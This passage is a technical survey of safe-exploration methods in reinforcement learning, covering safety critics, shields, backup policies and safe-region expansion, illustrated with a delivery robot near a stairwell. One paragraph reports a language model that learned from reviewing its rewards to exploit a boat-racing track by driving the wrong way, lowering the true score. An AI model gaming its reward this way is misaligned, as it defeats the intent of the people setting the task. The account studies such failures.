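The policy update maximises reward minus λ times the estimated risk, but it may change the policy's action probabilities only slightly on average (a KL divergence of at most 0.01, as in constrained policy optimization). If a proposed change is too large, the algorithm shrinks it, and after 20 unsuccessful attempts it keeps the old policy.

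Finally, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier λ. The update formula in the paper's appendix would reduce the penalty for risk after too many failures, whereas other Lagrangian methods increase it. The formula is presumably a misprint, because it contradicts the objective it is derived from. The next cycle starts with the new policy, the new critic and a new threshold.

### The threshold rule

The threshold ε depends on how safe the last batch was:

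ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V̂)

The agent should reject any action whose estimated failure probability exceeds (1 − γ)(χ − V̂), where γ is the discount, χ is the allowed failure rate and V̂ is the rate measured in the last batch. With a discount of 0.99, an allowed rate of 0.03 and a measured rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 0.02%. A discount of 0.99 corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead, so the factor 1 − γ spreads the unused allowance of 0.02 over those 100 steps.

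If the measured rate rises to 0.05, the threshold becomes −0.0002. No probability is negative, so an accurate critic would reject every action, and the agent would fall back on whichever of its 100 sampled actions had the lowest predicted probability of failure. The rate can easily reach 0.05 by chance, because one failure in a batch of 20 episodes is enough. In the first batch, the threshold is zero because the algorithm has no measurement yet and sets V̂ equal to χ.

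Even a positive threshold is stricter than the proof requires. The proof only needs a limit on how much *riskier* an action is than the policy's average action in the same state, but the algorithm applies this limit to the action's total risk. If 1% of episodes end in failure, the average first move carries a risk of about 1%, which is 50 times the threshold. Discounting lowers the critic's estimate if the failures come late, but the estimate for a failure 200 steps away would still be about 0.13%, more than six times the threshold.

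The agent therefore probably relies on the fallback for much of its training. One passage in the paper suggests that the agent always draws 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest rating, in which case the threshold would have no effect on its choice, but another describes 100 as a maximum.

The fallback can only choose among actions sampled from the policy. If the one safe action has a probability of 1% under the policy, 100 samples have a 37% chance of missing it. At 0.1%, the chance of missing it is about 90%.

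### What the bound guarantees

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability of each new policy is at most

χ + ζ − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the extra risk of an action. The last term comes from constrained policy optimization, where δ limits the size of the update and ε_C is the largest change in risk from following the new policy for one step.

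With the paper's settings (γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01) and its worst-case value of 2 for ε_C, the last term is about 2,800, so the bound is as uninformative as it was for constrained policy optimization. The overestimate Δ is supposed to cancel this term, but it would have to be about 28 to do so. If every estimate lies between 0 and 1, Δ can't be larger than 2, so no choice of α can cancel the term.

The last term is large mainly because it is divided by (1 − γ)². At a discount of 0.9 it is still about 25. At 0.5 it drops to 0.57, so with an allowed rate of 0.03 the bound is a meaningful 0.60, but the critic's estimate then covers only about the next two steps. The bound could also be meaningful at a higher discount if ε_C were much smaller than the worst case. At a discount of 0.99, the bound falls below 1 if ε_C is under about 0.0007. The new policy then may not raise the average risk of the next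 move by more than 0.07 percentage points in *any* state, and it violates this condition if it starts driving over the edge on even one square.

The proof also assumes that the agent executes only actions that pass the threshold, but the fallback lets it execute others. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee therefore doesn't hold early in training, while the critic is inaccurate.

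A further theorem bounds the total number of failures. If the allowed failure rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t counts the updates, the total grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps. The proof relies on the overestimate to cancel the same large term. Even if the bound held, failures could become rarer without ever stopping, as with the robot that falls on trips 1, 4, 9 and 16.

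### Fewer failures, but not none

The experimental results are more encouraging than the bound. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. In two, a point and a car each had to cross a maze with traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or without pushing it out of bounds. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. They compared the method with four others: constrained policy optimization; a standard algorithm with no safety measure; that same standard algorithm with a penalty of 10 per failure; and a method that uses disagreement among 20 critics as a sign of uncertainty.

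Conservative Safety Critics had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods and earned similar or higher rewards. Constrained policy optimization and the group of 20 critics also eventually brought the failure rate close to zero, but they took longer. The results come from four runs per task. On the walking task, every method started from a controller that could already keep the robot standing.

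With the allowed failure rate set to zero, the agents still failed quite a few times. The threshold can then never be positive, so the agent depends entirely on the critic's ranking of the sampled actions, which is poor early in training. Failures dropped quickly after about 500 episodes, which is too late for a robot that breaks when it falls.

In the car maze, the researchers put 1,000 recorded transitions into the replay buffer before training and labelled each as inside or outside a trap. This made every method fail less often, and the conservative critic improved markedly.

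### Why critic and policy destabilise each other

More data would gradually correct the early critic if the policy stayed the same. But the policy changes after every batch, and each change can make the critic wrong again, even about squares the robot has visited many times.

Srinivasan and colleagues describe how this happens with old data. If the buffer contains trips by an early, random policy, a cautious move can look dangerous because reckless moves followed it. In the stairwell example, moving onto the square beside the edge had a risk of 0.2 under a policy that then drove east a quarter of the time. If the policy has since stopped driving east but the estimate is still 0.2, a threshold of 0.1 blocks the move. The robot then never enters the square, so it never gathers the data that would correct the estimate. If the only route to the desk crosses that square, the robot can no longer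 make deliveries.

Their remedy is to train the critic on trips in which the veto was already active. The critic then rates the square as safe, partly because the veto blocks the fatal move there. If the critic later stops predicting that the move is fatal, its low risk estimate for the square will be wrong too.

New states are a bigger danger. Suppose the robot spends its first 200 trips in the west wing, and then a policy update that makes it better at its task sends it into the east wing for the first time. The critic's neural network produces an estimate for every square there, but only by extrapolating from squares in the west wing. If nearly all of those squares were safe, it may rate an open lift shaft as safe too.

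Optimisation makes the errors worse, because it favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates. Suppose each of 100 sampled actions has a true failure probability of 5%, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The lowest of the 100 estimates will be about 2.5 standard deviations below the truth, or close to zero. The agent picks the action with that estimate, but still faces a 5% risk of failure. The policy update favours such errors too, since it shifts the policy towards high-reward actions with low estimated risk.

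A failure raises the measured failure rate, which lowers the threshold. The lower threshold changes the actions the agent executes, and so changes the data for the next critic. When the critic works well, failures become rare in its training data, so it can forget them as a DQN does.

Limiting the size of each update slows this process but doesn't stop it. Small changes can add up to a large one over 100 updates, and the limit still allows large changes in rarely visited states. Conservative estimates help where the policy has moved away from recorded actions, but the extra term in the loss covers only states in the buffer, so the critic still has to generalise from those states to a corridor the robot has never entered.

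### Letting the agent fail somewhere else first

If the critic is least reliable at the start, the agent could train it before the real task begins. Srinivasan and colleagues do this with SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). The agent first practises an easier version of the task where failure is tolerable, such as in a simulator. It explores widely and deliberately tries actions just below the risk threshold, where the critic most needs training to distinguish safe from unsafe actions. The agent then learns the real task while the critic blocks actions above the risk threshold. The published procedure for this second phase updates the policy but not the critic, so the critic can become outdated.

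In one test of SQRL, a simulated agent could reach a goal by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer way round. It fell into the lava on about 1% of attempts while learning. In another, a simulated four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster gait. A robot trained with a standard algorithm and the same practice, but no safety critic, fell about three times as often. In a third test, a robot hand had to rotate a cube. It dropped the cube least often when trained with SQRL, but performed the task better with the standard algorithm.

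The risk threshold also affected the agent's route. At a threshold of 0.05 it went round the lava pits, and at 0.2 it took the bridge. Finding a suitable threshold takes trial and error, so Srinivasan and colleagues recommend tuning it in the practice phase too.

They prove that every policy in the second phase stays within the risk threshold, but only under strong assumptions. The critic must be exact for everything it has seen, and the practice data must cover every state and action that comes up in the real task. An action must lead to failure either with a probability above the threshold or not at all, which excludes small risks such as a wheel that occasionally slips. From every state where the agent hasn't failed, some action must be able to lead to another such state, so a deterministic environment can't have points of no return. They make these assumptions only for the proof, and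 they name unfamiliar inputs to the critic as a problem for future work.

How well a learned predictor of failure transfers to new environments depends on its inputs. In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) trained a classifier in a 10 × 10 grid to recognise states from which the agent had collided with a moving obstacle within two steps. Its inputs were the distance to the obstacle and the directions the agent and the obstacle faced. The best version classified 92% of states correctly. Because it didn't depend on the agent's position, they could reuse it in new 15 × 15 grids, where it reduced collisions.

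### A separate policy for getting out of danger

A veto only filters the actions a policy proposes, and a policy trained to finish a task may rarely propose a retreat. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore train a *task policy* only to maximize reward and a separate *recovery policy* only to minimize risk. If the critic rates the task policy's proposed action as too risky, the recovery policy selects the action for that step.

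The critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded failures before the agent starts training on the task. In the navigation tasks, the researchers collected these recordings by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle from many starting points. The recordings don't have to show the task being completed. Collecting them still involves failures, but people can choose when and how those failures happen.

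Switching between policies creates a problem for learning. Suppose the task policy proposes driving east over the edge of a stairwell and the recovery policy drives west instead. If the task policy learns from the west move, it gets no feedback on proposing east and keeps proposing it. The algorithm therefore records the outcome as though east had caused it, so the task policy learns that proposing east moves the robot west and wastes time. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

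Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by the ratio of successes to failures over all of training, after adding one to each count. On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. One of the other methods, SQRL, used the same critic and the same recorded failures, so much of the advantage seems to come from the separate recovery policy. In three runs on a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, Recovery RL's ratio was three times the next best.

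This ratio can be misleading when failures are catastrophic. An agent with 99 successes and 9 failures has a ratio of 10, and so does an agent with 999 successes and 99 failures.

Performance on a block-grasping task became much worse when the researchers removed the training on recorded failures. It fell far less when they instead stopped updating the critic and recovery policy during the task. The agent's safety therefore came mostly from failures recorded beforehand. It didn't need many, since performance held up with 1,000 recorded transitions instead of 20,000, though it dropped with fewer than 1,000.

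In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when failures occurred. The critic had detected the danger, but either the recovery policy was not good enough or the detection came too late to prevent failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the agent could call a human supervisor in such cases, which would help only if enough time remained.

The two-policy design doesn't remove the instability either, because the same action proposed by the task policy can lead to a different outcome whenever the critic or the recovery policy changes. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that these changes can happen even within an episode, and that theorists are still working out how to analyse learning under such conditions.

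### Imagining the next few steps

An agent can also use a learned model of the environment to foresee failure. It can simulate short continuations of its current trajectory and penalise those that end in an unsafe state, rather than rely on a critic's single number. Short simulations suit the assumption in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* that an irrecoverable state leads to an unsafe one within a fixed horizon of H steps.

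Under that assumption, designers can calculate how large the penalty must be. Suppose chance plays no part, rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and the agent counts a reward of −C for every step after an imagined failure. A trip that enters an irrecoverable state can earn at most r_max per step for H steps, followed by −C forever. A trip that stays safe earns at least r_min at every step. The safe trip is always worth more if

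C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 if failure follows within H = 10 steps, 1.7 if H = 100, and 151 if H = 500. The designers need to know H and the range of rewards, but not the probability of a fall, which they needed to set a penalty on the route along the stairwell. If the wheels can slip, that probability matters again, because a small chance of a large penalty may be worth taking.

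The calculation also assumes an accurate model. If the model predicts solid floor where the stairwell is, no penalty is large enough to prevent the fall. The model and the policy can destabilise each other, as a critic and a policy can, because an improved policy may take the agent where the model has never been tested.

### Rules inferred from one-bit warnings

Neural-network critics need many examples partly because they start without any concept of a hazard. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested whether language models can learn from far fewer. The model controls an agent in a small grid world and receives the ordinary reward, plus one bit per step that indicates whether the action was dangerous, but not why.

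After three attempts, the model reads the record, looks for actions that preceded warnings and writes rules in plain English. These rules go into its instructions for the next three attempts, and the experiment ends after three such rounds. The model's weights never change, so it carries over only the written rules. They replace a critic, with the advantage that a person can read them.

In one environment, a box blocks the direct path to the goal. Pushing the box straight down earns a visible reward of 45 but traps it permanently in a corner, while a detour that keeps it movable earns 43. A score hidden from the agent is 35 for the direct path and 43 for the detour. Guided by the warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that entering the box's square from the north was dangerous. In two of three runs, it received no warnings in the final round, but in the third it still received three.

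With this model, the median number of warnings in the final round was zero across five environments. Gallego also tested a version that reviewed its attempts without the warnings, and in a boat-racing game it did worse than a fixed prompt. With the fixed prompt, the model went round the track in the right direction and had a median hidden score of 20. After reviewing its rewards, it learned to exploit the track by going in the wrong direction, and the median fell to −10.

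When half of all harmless steps also triggered a warning, the hidden score fell by an average of 15% across the five environments. It fell by 59% in the environment with the subtlest hazard, where the agent had to behave the same way whether or not a supervisor was present. The model could filter out many false alarms by requiring a warning to recur at the same place in at least two attempts, but this would delay its response to a real hazard until the second accident.

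The grids are tiny, and the warning signal is idealised because it comes directly from the hidden score and arrives immediately after the dangerous step. The agent still has to push the box into the corner before it learns not to, although it may need only a few such mistakes. A person who could recognise the danger and give the same one-bit warning *before* the push would prevent those mistakes too.

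## Shields and backup policies

A safety critic has to learn from failures, so it can't protect the delivery robot on its first trip. Protection from the first move has to come from people who already know something about the danger. If the designers know about the stairwell, they can build a *shield*, a component outside the learner that checks each proposed action and replaces unsafe ones. They may instead have a *backup policy*, a cautious behavior, such as braking to a stop, that takes over whenever the learner's action looks too risky.

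### Computing a shield for the stairwell

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment. Suppose the designers have now found the stairwell, and the floor has eight squares:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | corridor | corridor | corridor | desk |
| **B** | mail room | top of ramp | bottom of ramp | stairwell |

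The robot starts in the mail room and delivers to the desk. The ramp is so slippery that a robot on B2 slides to B3 and then into the stairwell, whatever it does.

The designers first write the rule in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. In this language, G means "always", so the rule is

G(not in the stairwell).

They then write an *abstraction*, a simplified model that must include every outcome each move could really have. It doesn't need probabilities or rewards.

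An algorithm then treats the task as a game. The robot chooses moves, the environment chooses among the outcomes in the model, and the robot loses if it breaks the rule. To find the squares from which the robot can always follow the rule, the algorithm starts with every square except the stairwell and repeatedly removes any square where every move could take the robot out of the set. In the first round it removes B3, because every move there ends in the stairwell. In the second round it removes B2, because every move there leads to B3. In the third round it finds nothing to remove, since the robot can still drive north from the mail room.

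The five remaining squares form the *winning region*, and the shield permits a move only if every possible outcome is in that region. This blocks four moves: east from B1, and south from A2, A3 and A4. The route north and then east along the corridor stays open. The robot did not have to fall for the algorithm to identify the top of the ramp as a point of no return. If the rule and the model are right, a robot with this shield can explore at random from its first trip and never fall.

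The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or check the chosen action afterwards and replace it if necessary. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far.

### Rules about timing

Temporal logic can also express rules about order and timing. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples, an agent learns to run a hot-water tank cheaply. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry, and after each change the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. If X means "one second later", part of the rule is

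G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)).

The inflow can reach 2 litres per second, so opening the valve may add 6 litres before the agent can close it again. The shield therefore stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues computed this shield in under a second, and the shields for two grid worlds and a simulated car in two seconds or less. The car had to drive around a block without hitting a wall. Without a shield, it was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules about when to surface, and the agent followed both without losing any performance. But neither rule covers enemies, so the submarine could still lose lives to them.

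### Wrong rules and wrong models

A shield's rule, like any list of unsafe states, gives no protection against hazards the designers left out. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an approximate model of when actions are unsafe, and argue that this requirement is unavoidable.

A model can also make the shield too cautious. Suppose the designers add wheel slip to the model, so that any move might take the robot one square to the left or right of its intended direction. Driving east from A2 could then end on the ramp, so the shield would block it. On every square of the winning region except A1, the only permitted move would be into a wall, and the robot would reach the desk only by slipping there. The shield doesn't account for probabilities, so it would impose the same restrictions whether the wheels slipped on one move in ten or one in a million.

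If the model leaves out something that can happen, the shield may stop working. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the robot wins the game as soon as the environment does something the model excludes, and from then on the shield permits every action. If the designers leave out slipping and the robot slips once from A2 to A3, the shield will then let it drive south onto the ramp. A more careful design would stop the robot and call an engineer.

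Researchers have continued to work on the rules that shields enforce. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) deals with rules that contain adjustable parameters. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns repairing a shield's rules while preserving *liveness*, the requirement that something good eventually happens. If a robot can reach the desk only by slipping, a shield that stops it from slipping keeps it safe but violates liveness, because the robot never reaches the desk.

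### Correcting continuous actions

Many robots choose a speed and a direction rather than one of four moves, so a shield can't simply list the permitted actions. A *safety layer* instead moves the proposed action to the nearest permitted one. In the version that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, tested, it solves

minimise ½‖a − π(s)‖² subject to g(s)ᵀa + c̄(s) ≤ δ,

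where π(s) is the policy's action, c̄(s) is the current cost, g(s) is a learned estimate of how each part of the action changes the cost, and δ is the limit. Suppose the robot proposes to drive east at 0.8 metres per second and north at 0.3. If the cost is now 0.3, rises by 0.5 for each metre per second of eastward speed and must stay below 0.5, the layer cuts the eastward speed to 0.4 and leaves the northward speed alone.

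Zhang and colleagues tried this on six simulated tasks, and the results were poor. After training, the agents still broke the rules on 2.6% to 18.8% of steps. A quadrotor that had to follow a path without leaving a permitted area broke that rule on 39% of steps over the whole of training, compared with 42% for an algorithm with no safety measure. Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the linear estimate and the layer's ability to predict only one step ahead. They got much better results by training the policy to propose nearly safe actions and then using a safety critic to correct them in up to 20 small adjustments. On a task with a speed limit, the agent broke the limit on 39% of steps with correction alone, 5% with training alone and 0.6% with both.

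A *control barrier function* deals with the short horizon by describing how much room for safe action is left. It is a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere, and every safe state must have at least one action that satisfies

h(s′) ≥ (1 − α) h(s),

where s′ is the next state and α is a number above 0 and at most 1. (In continuous time, the condition is dh/dt ≥ −αh.) The agent may use up only a fraction α of the remaining margin at each step, so it never reaches a negative value.

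For the car speeding towards a curb, h can be the distance to the curb minus the stopping distance, which is 31 metres at 80 km/h. At ten decisions per second, h falls by 2.2 metres per decision. With α at 0.1, the car therefore has to start slowing down when h is about 22 metres, which is when the car is about 53 metres from the curb.

This calculation depends on knowing how well the brakes work. On a wet road where the car can brake only half as hard, it needs 62 metres to stop, but the barrier function doesn't require it to slow down until 9 metres past the last point where it could have stopped in time.

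### Handing over to a backup policy

Designers who can't write down a rule for every action may still have a policy that is safe from the starting position. For example, the delivery robot could stay in the mail room. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) uses such a policy to protect a learner in its algorithm, SAILR. The backup policy doesn't have to be good at the task or safe from every state.

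For each proposed action a, SAILR compares the estimated probability of failure if the agent takes a and then follows the backup policy μ with the probability if it follows μ straight away:

A(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) − Q_C(s, μ).

The backup policy takes over if this difference, the *advantage*, is above a threshold η. Comparing the two risks matters in states that are already dangerous. If the backup policy fails 30% of the time from some state, a fixed 10% limit on risk could block an action that fails only 20% of the time. SAILR would allow the action because it is safer than the backup.

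The shielded agent's discounted probability of failure is at most

Q_C(start, μ) + (η + σ) / (1 − γ),

where σ measures how far the estimates may understate the risk at each step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and perfect estimates, a threshold of 0.0001 adds at most one percentage point to the backup's estimated risk. A threshold of 0.01 adds up to 100 points, which makes the guarantee useless. The estimates therefore have to be very good from the beginning. Wagener and colleagues obtained them from a model of the robot's movements or a previously fitted network, and used the distance to the unsafe region so that the estimated risk rose before a failure.

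The learner trains as though each intervention ended the episode with a reward of −1. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a failure earns 0, so the learner has a reason to avoid interventions. Engineers can train it with any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, without a cost limit or a multiplier.

The restriction can also make the final policy worse. If the best policy would often trigger the backup, the learner can't collect the experience needed to find it.

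Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a point robot that had to circle at high speed inside a narrow region and on a simulated two-legged runner that had to keep one part of its body within a height range. They compared it with constrained policy optimization, a Lagrangian method and Conservative Safety Critics. SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training.

### When the shield comes off

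A shield can prevent every fall in training and still produce an unsafe policy. In the mail room, the robot may propose driving east, onto the ramp, and the shield sends it north instead. If the learning algorithm credits the proposed move with the reward that follows, the robot learns that proposing east leads to a delivery. East and north then have the same value, and a robot that breaks ties at random has a 50% chance of driving onto the ramp on its first trip without the shield.

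Alshiekh and colleagues also considered penalising the agent for proposing unsafe actions, but this doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids them either. They therefore keep the shield active after training. That may not be possible if the shield relies on equipment or slow calculations available only during training.

SAILR is meant to produce a policy that is safe without the backup, but whether it does depends on the intervention rule. For the two-legged runner, Wagener and colleagues also tried a simple rule based on the predicted height after the next action. There were no violations during training with this rule, but the final policy was consistently unsafe without it. They think the rule probably left the learner in states where every action triggered an intervention. The learner then can't use the penalty to choose between actions, and earlier rewards may outweigh it. With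 a penalty of 1, a run that earns 50 points before an intervention is still worth 49. Rules based on predictions several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe without the backup.

### Scripted emergency procedures

Some backup policies are only a few lines of code. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides*, Daoudi, Robu and colleagues (2023) used scripted emergency procedures in three simulated tasks where violations had a penalty of −1,000. In Safe Cartpole Swingup, a cart had to swing up a pole while staying within 1.9 units of the centre of its track. In Point-Circle, a robot had to follow a circle without crossing two barriers, and in Point-Reach it had to reach a target among five obstacles. The procedures pushed the cart or robot away from danger as soon as it entered a marked zone.

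The simplest method was to switch strictly to the procedure inside the zone. The researchers' own method, PAG, also used the procedure there but let the agent learn a small adjustment to its actions, starting at zero and growing during training. They compared both with an agent that had no procedure and with one that had a training penalty for departing from it. The scores show average performance over training, with 1 representing the best reward any agent reached:

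| Method | Safe Cartpole Swingup | Point-Circle | Point-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 0.01 | 0.39 | −0.29 |
| Penalty for departing from it | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Strict switching | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| PAG | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Daoudi and colleagues report that both switching methods kept the agents safe throughout learning. In most cases, the agents with the penalty still violated the constraints early in training, because a penalty only influences the policy and can't override an action.

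These results depend on switching early enough. The procedure took over when the cart was only 0.2 units from the centre, so it controlled almost 90% of the permitted track. When Daoudi and colleagues moved the trigger further out, strict switching led to violations. PAG's adjustment also needed a size limit, which they chose by trying several values. A bad setting could destroy a real machine, so engineers would have to calculate the trigger beforehand or accept a very cautious one. Adjusting the trigger as the agent learns requires uncertainty estimates as well as a backup policy.

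### Never repeating a mistake

If nobody can supply a rule or a backup policy, the agent can build its own shield from its mistakes. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) does this with an algorithm called ShieldPPO. After every catastrophe, the algorithm stores the state and the action that caused it in a table, and from then on it blocks that action in that state. The table keeps a record of rare failures that a neural network might forget.

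On the eight-square floor, Alshiekh and colleagues' shield blocks all four fatal moves before the robot's first trip. Shperberg and colleagues accept that the agent has to make each mistake once, so a robot that started with an empty table of fatal moves could fall four times. Ten robots with separate tables could fall 40 times in total, but if they shared one table and took turns, they would fall at most four times.

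ShieldPPO was tested in a grid world where lava covered different squares in different episodes. About 94% of episodes had no lava, but there were around 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements, and the agent couldn't apply what it learned from one to another. ShieldPPO never repeated a mistake and was the only algorithm to settle on the best policy. The others all repeated at least one mistake within 200 episodes. Two versions of a risk-averse algorithm had a lower mistake rate, but only because they hardly moved. In another test, ten agents that shared a table learned the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate tables. But with so many arrangements, an agent can keep meeting hazards that aren't in the table.

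The table also works only if the agent returns to exactly the same state. A real robot almost never stands in exactly the same position twice, so the stored entry wouldn't match. Shperberg and colleagues suggest adding a neural network that recognises similar states, but the network could block safe actions and, if used without the table, could let the agent repeat a mistake.

The algorithm also has to identify which action caused the catastrophe. The delivery robot falls at the bottom of the ramp, but its mistake was driving east from the mail room. If the table stored only the last move before the fall, the robot would drive onto the ramp again. Shperberg and colleagues avoid this problem in their tests by telling the agent immediately when an action is catastrophic. For use outside such tests, they suggest running a simulator backwards to find the action that made the accident unavoidable,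 or asking experts to investigate, as they do after plane crashes.

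## Expanding a known safe region

ShieldPPO has to make every mistake once because its table carries no information from one state to another. If neighbouring states are about equally dangerous, the delivery robot can instead start in a small area that its designers know to be safe, measure the conditions there, and work out which nearby places must also be safe before it enters them.

### A corridor with a tilted floor

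Suppose the floor of a corridor tilts more in some places than in others, and a sensor measures how many more degrees of tilt the robot's wheels could take before slipping. This number is the *safety margin*, and a position is safe if its margin is zero or more. At position 0, where the robot starts, the margin is 4 degrees. The designers know that the margin changes by at most 2 degrees per metre. It therefore cannot fall below zero within 2 metres of the start, so the robot can certify every position in that range as safe without visiting it.

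The robot then drives to 1.5 metres, inside the certified stretch, and measures a margin of 3 degrees. From there the margin needs at least another 1.5 metres to reach zero, so the certificate now extends to 3 metres. In general, a margin q(z) at position z certifies position x if

q(z) − L·d(x, z) ≥ 0,

where d(x, z) is the distance between the two positions and L, the *Lipschitz constant*, is the fastest rate at which the margin can change.

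Progress slows near the true boundary. If the margin keeps falling at the rate the robot has seen so far, it reaches zero at 6 metres. Each time the robot drives to the end of the certified stretch and measures again, the stretch grows by a third of the remaining distance, first from 3 metres to 4 and then to about 4.7. The stretch never reaches 6 metres, so practical algorithms stop at a chosen accuracy.

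Now suppose the floor is too steep between 6 and 7 metres and level beyond that. The robot can never certify the far side as safe. The margin is zero at 6 metres and changes by at most 2 degrees per metre, so at 5 metres it is at most 2 degrees. A measurement there can certify positions only up to the start of the steep section, and the same is true of measurements anywhere else on the near side. If the desk is at 10 metres and there is no safe way round, the robot will never make a delivery, however many measurements it takes.

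The method also needs a warning signal that changes gradually. The floor beside an open stairwell can be level right up to the edge, so a tilt sensor would show a large safety margin until the robot fell. With L set at 2, the robot would certify a stretch of floor as safe even though it included the drop.

### Noisy measurements and the way back

Real sensors are noisy, so the robot has to estimate the margin. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that fits a smooth curve to the measurements and gives an uncertainty at every point, small near the measurements and large far from them. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) uses this model to bound the margin at β standard deviations below and above the estimate. The lower bound replaces q(z) in the certification rule. If the estimate at 1.5 metres is 3 degrees with a standard deviation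 of 0.2, and β is 3, the lower bound is 2.4 degrees. The certificate then reaches 2.7 metres instead of 3, and repeated measurements can recover the difference.

Turchetta and colleagues keep a position only if it has a good margin and the robot can both reach it and get back through certified positions. The margin isn't enough by itself because a robot at the top of a slippery ramp, for example, may be safe for the moment but will slide down if it stops there.

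The same three researchers had combined these two requirements in 2016, in a method that maps the whole safe area by measuring wherever the model is most uncertain along its edge. Their 2019 algorithm, GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), measures only what the task requires, so a robot on its way to a desk at the north end of a building doesn't measure a sloping storeroom in the south. GoOSE keeps two regions. The *pessimistic* region contains the positions that the lower bound certifies as safe, and the *optimistic* region contains every position that the upper bound has not yet ruled out. An ordinary planner with no safety measures picks a destination in the optimistic region. If the destination is also in the pessimistic region, the robot goes there. Otherwise, GoOSE finds certified positions where a measurement could help extend the certificate towards the destination, and the robot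 measures at the most uncertain of them. This repeats until GoOSE has either certified the destination or ruled it out. If it rules the destination out, the planner picks another.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every position the robot visits during the whole run is safe. This is much stronger than a limit on each step or trip. The proof requires a safe starting area, moves whose outcomes are certain, and known limits on how irregular the margin can be. But in their experiments, they set β to 3 rather than the larger value from the proof. They also dropped the Lipschitz constant, because it is hard to estimate for an unknown function, and used the confidence bounds directly. They report that a β of 3 is safe in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover the version they tested.

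The researchers compared GoOSE with the 2016 method on terrain maps of 16 sites on Mars, where a simulated rover had to find a safe path to a target. GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements to find its first path, with 13% of the travel cost and 38% of the computing time per step. A third method, SEO, had less than 1% of the travel cost of the 2016 method, but took five times as long to compute and isn't guaranteed to find a path even if one exists. Before the rover started, the researchers tuned the Gaussian process for each site with 1,000 noisy measurements from random locations, which on Mars could come from satellite images.

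*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) extended safe-set expansion to robots whose position and speed vary continuously. The method certifies states with a *Lyapunov function*, which resembles the height of a ball in a bowl. If the function decreases at every step, the system can't leave the region where it started. According to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, the method needs someone to reset the system manually at every time step, and it divides the state space into a grid to calculate the safe set. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 values per variable, two variables require 10,000 cells and six require a trillion.

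### Practising somewhere similar

When wheels can slip, the robot also has to learn how likely each outcome of a move is, and it can't safely learn this by trying a dangerous move. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) describes an agent that practises a similar move somewhere safe. The paper's example is a tightrope walker who trains on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two skyscrapers. The delivery robot could practise on a copy of the ramp with a padded wall at the bottom.

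The designers must supply the analogy. For each pair of moves, they state which outcomes correspond and give a limit Δ on the total difference between the two sets of probabilities. If Δ is 0.02, the chance of a slip on the real ramp can differ from the chance on the copy by at most 2 percentage points. The algorithm, called ASE, plans the best route assuming that uncertain moves turn out well. The robot follows this route only when ASE can show that doing so will never force it into a dangerous action. Until then, the robot practises moves similar to those on the route.

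With high probability, every step of an arbitrarily long run is safe, whereas a limit on the risk of each step would let small risks add up. Roderick and colleagues also exclude "safe islands", which are safe to enter and stay in but have no safe way out.

The agent must know in advance which actions are immediately dangerous, so it only has to learn which harmless-looking actions lead to them. This takes longer when the rarest possible outcome is less likely, because the agent needs more trials without that outcome to rule it out.

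### Making sure of a return path

Moldovan and Abbeel also require the agent to have a way home with probability at least δ under its *belief*, which assigns a probability to every possible version of the building.

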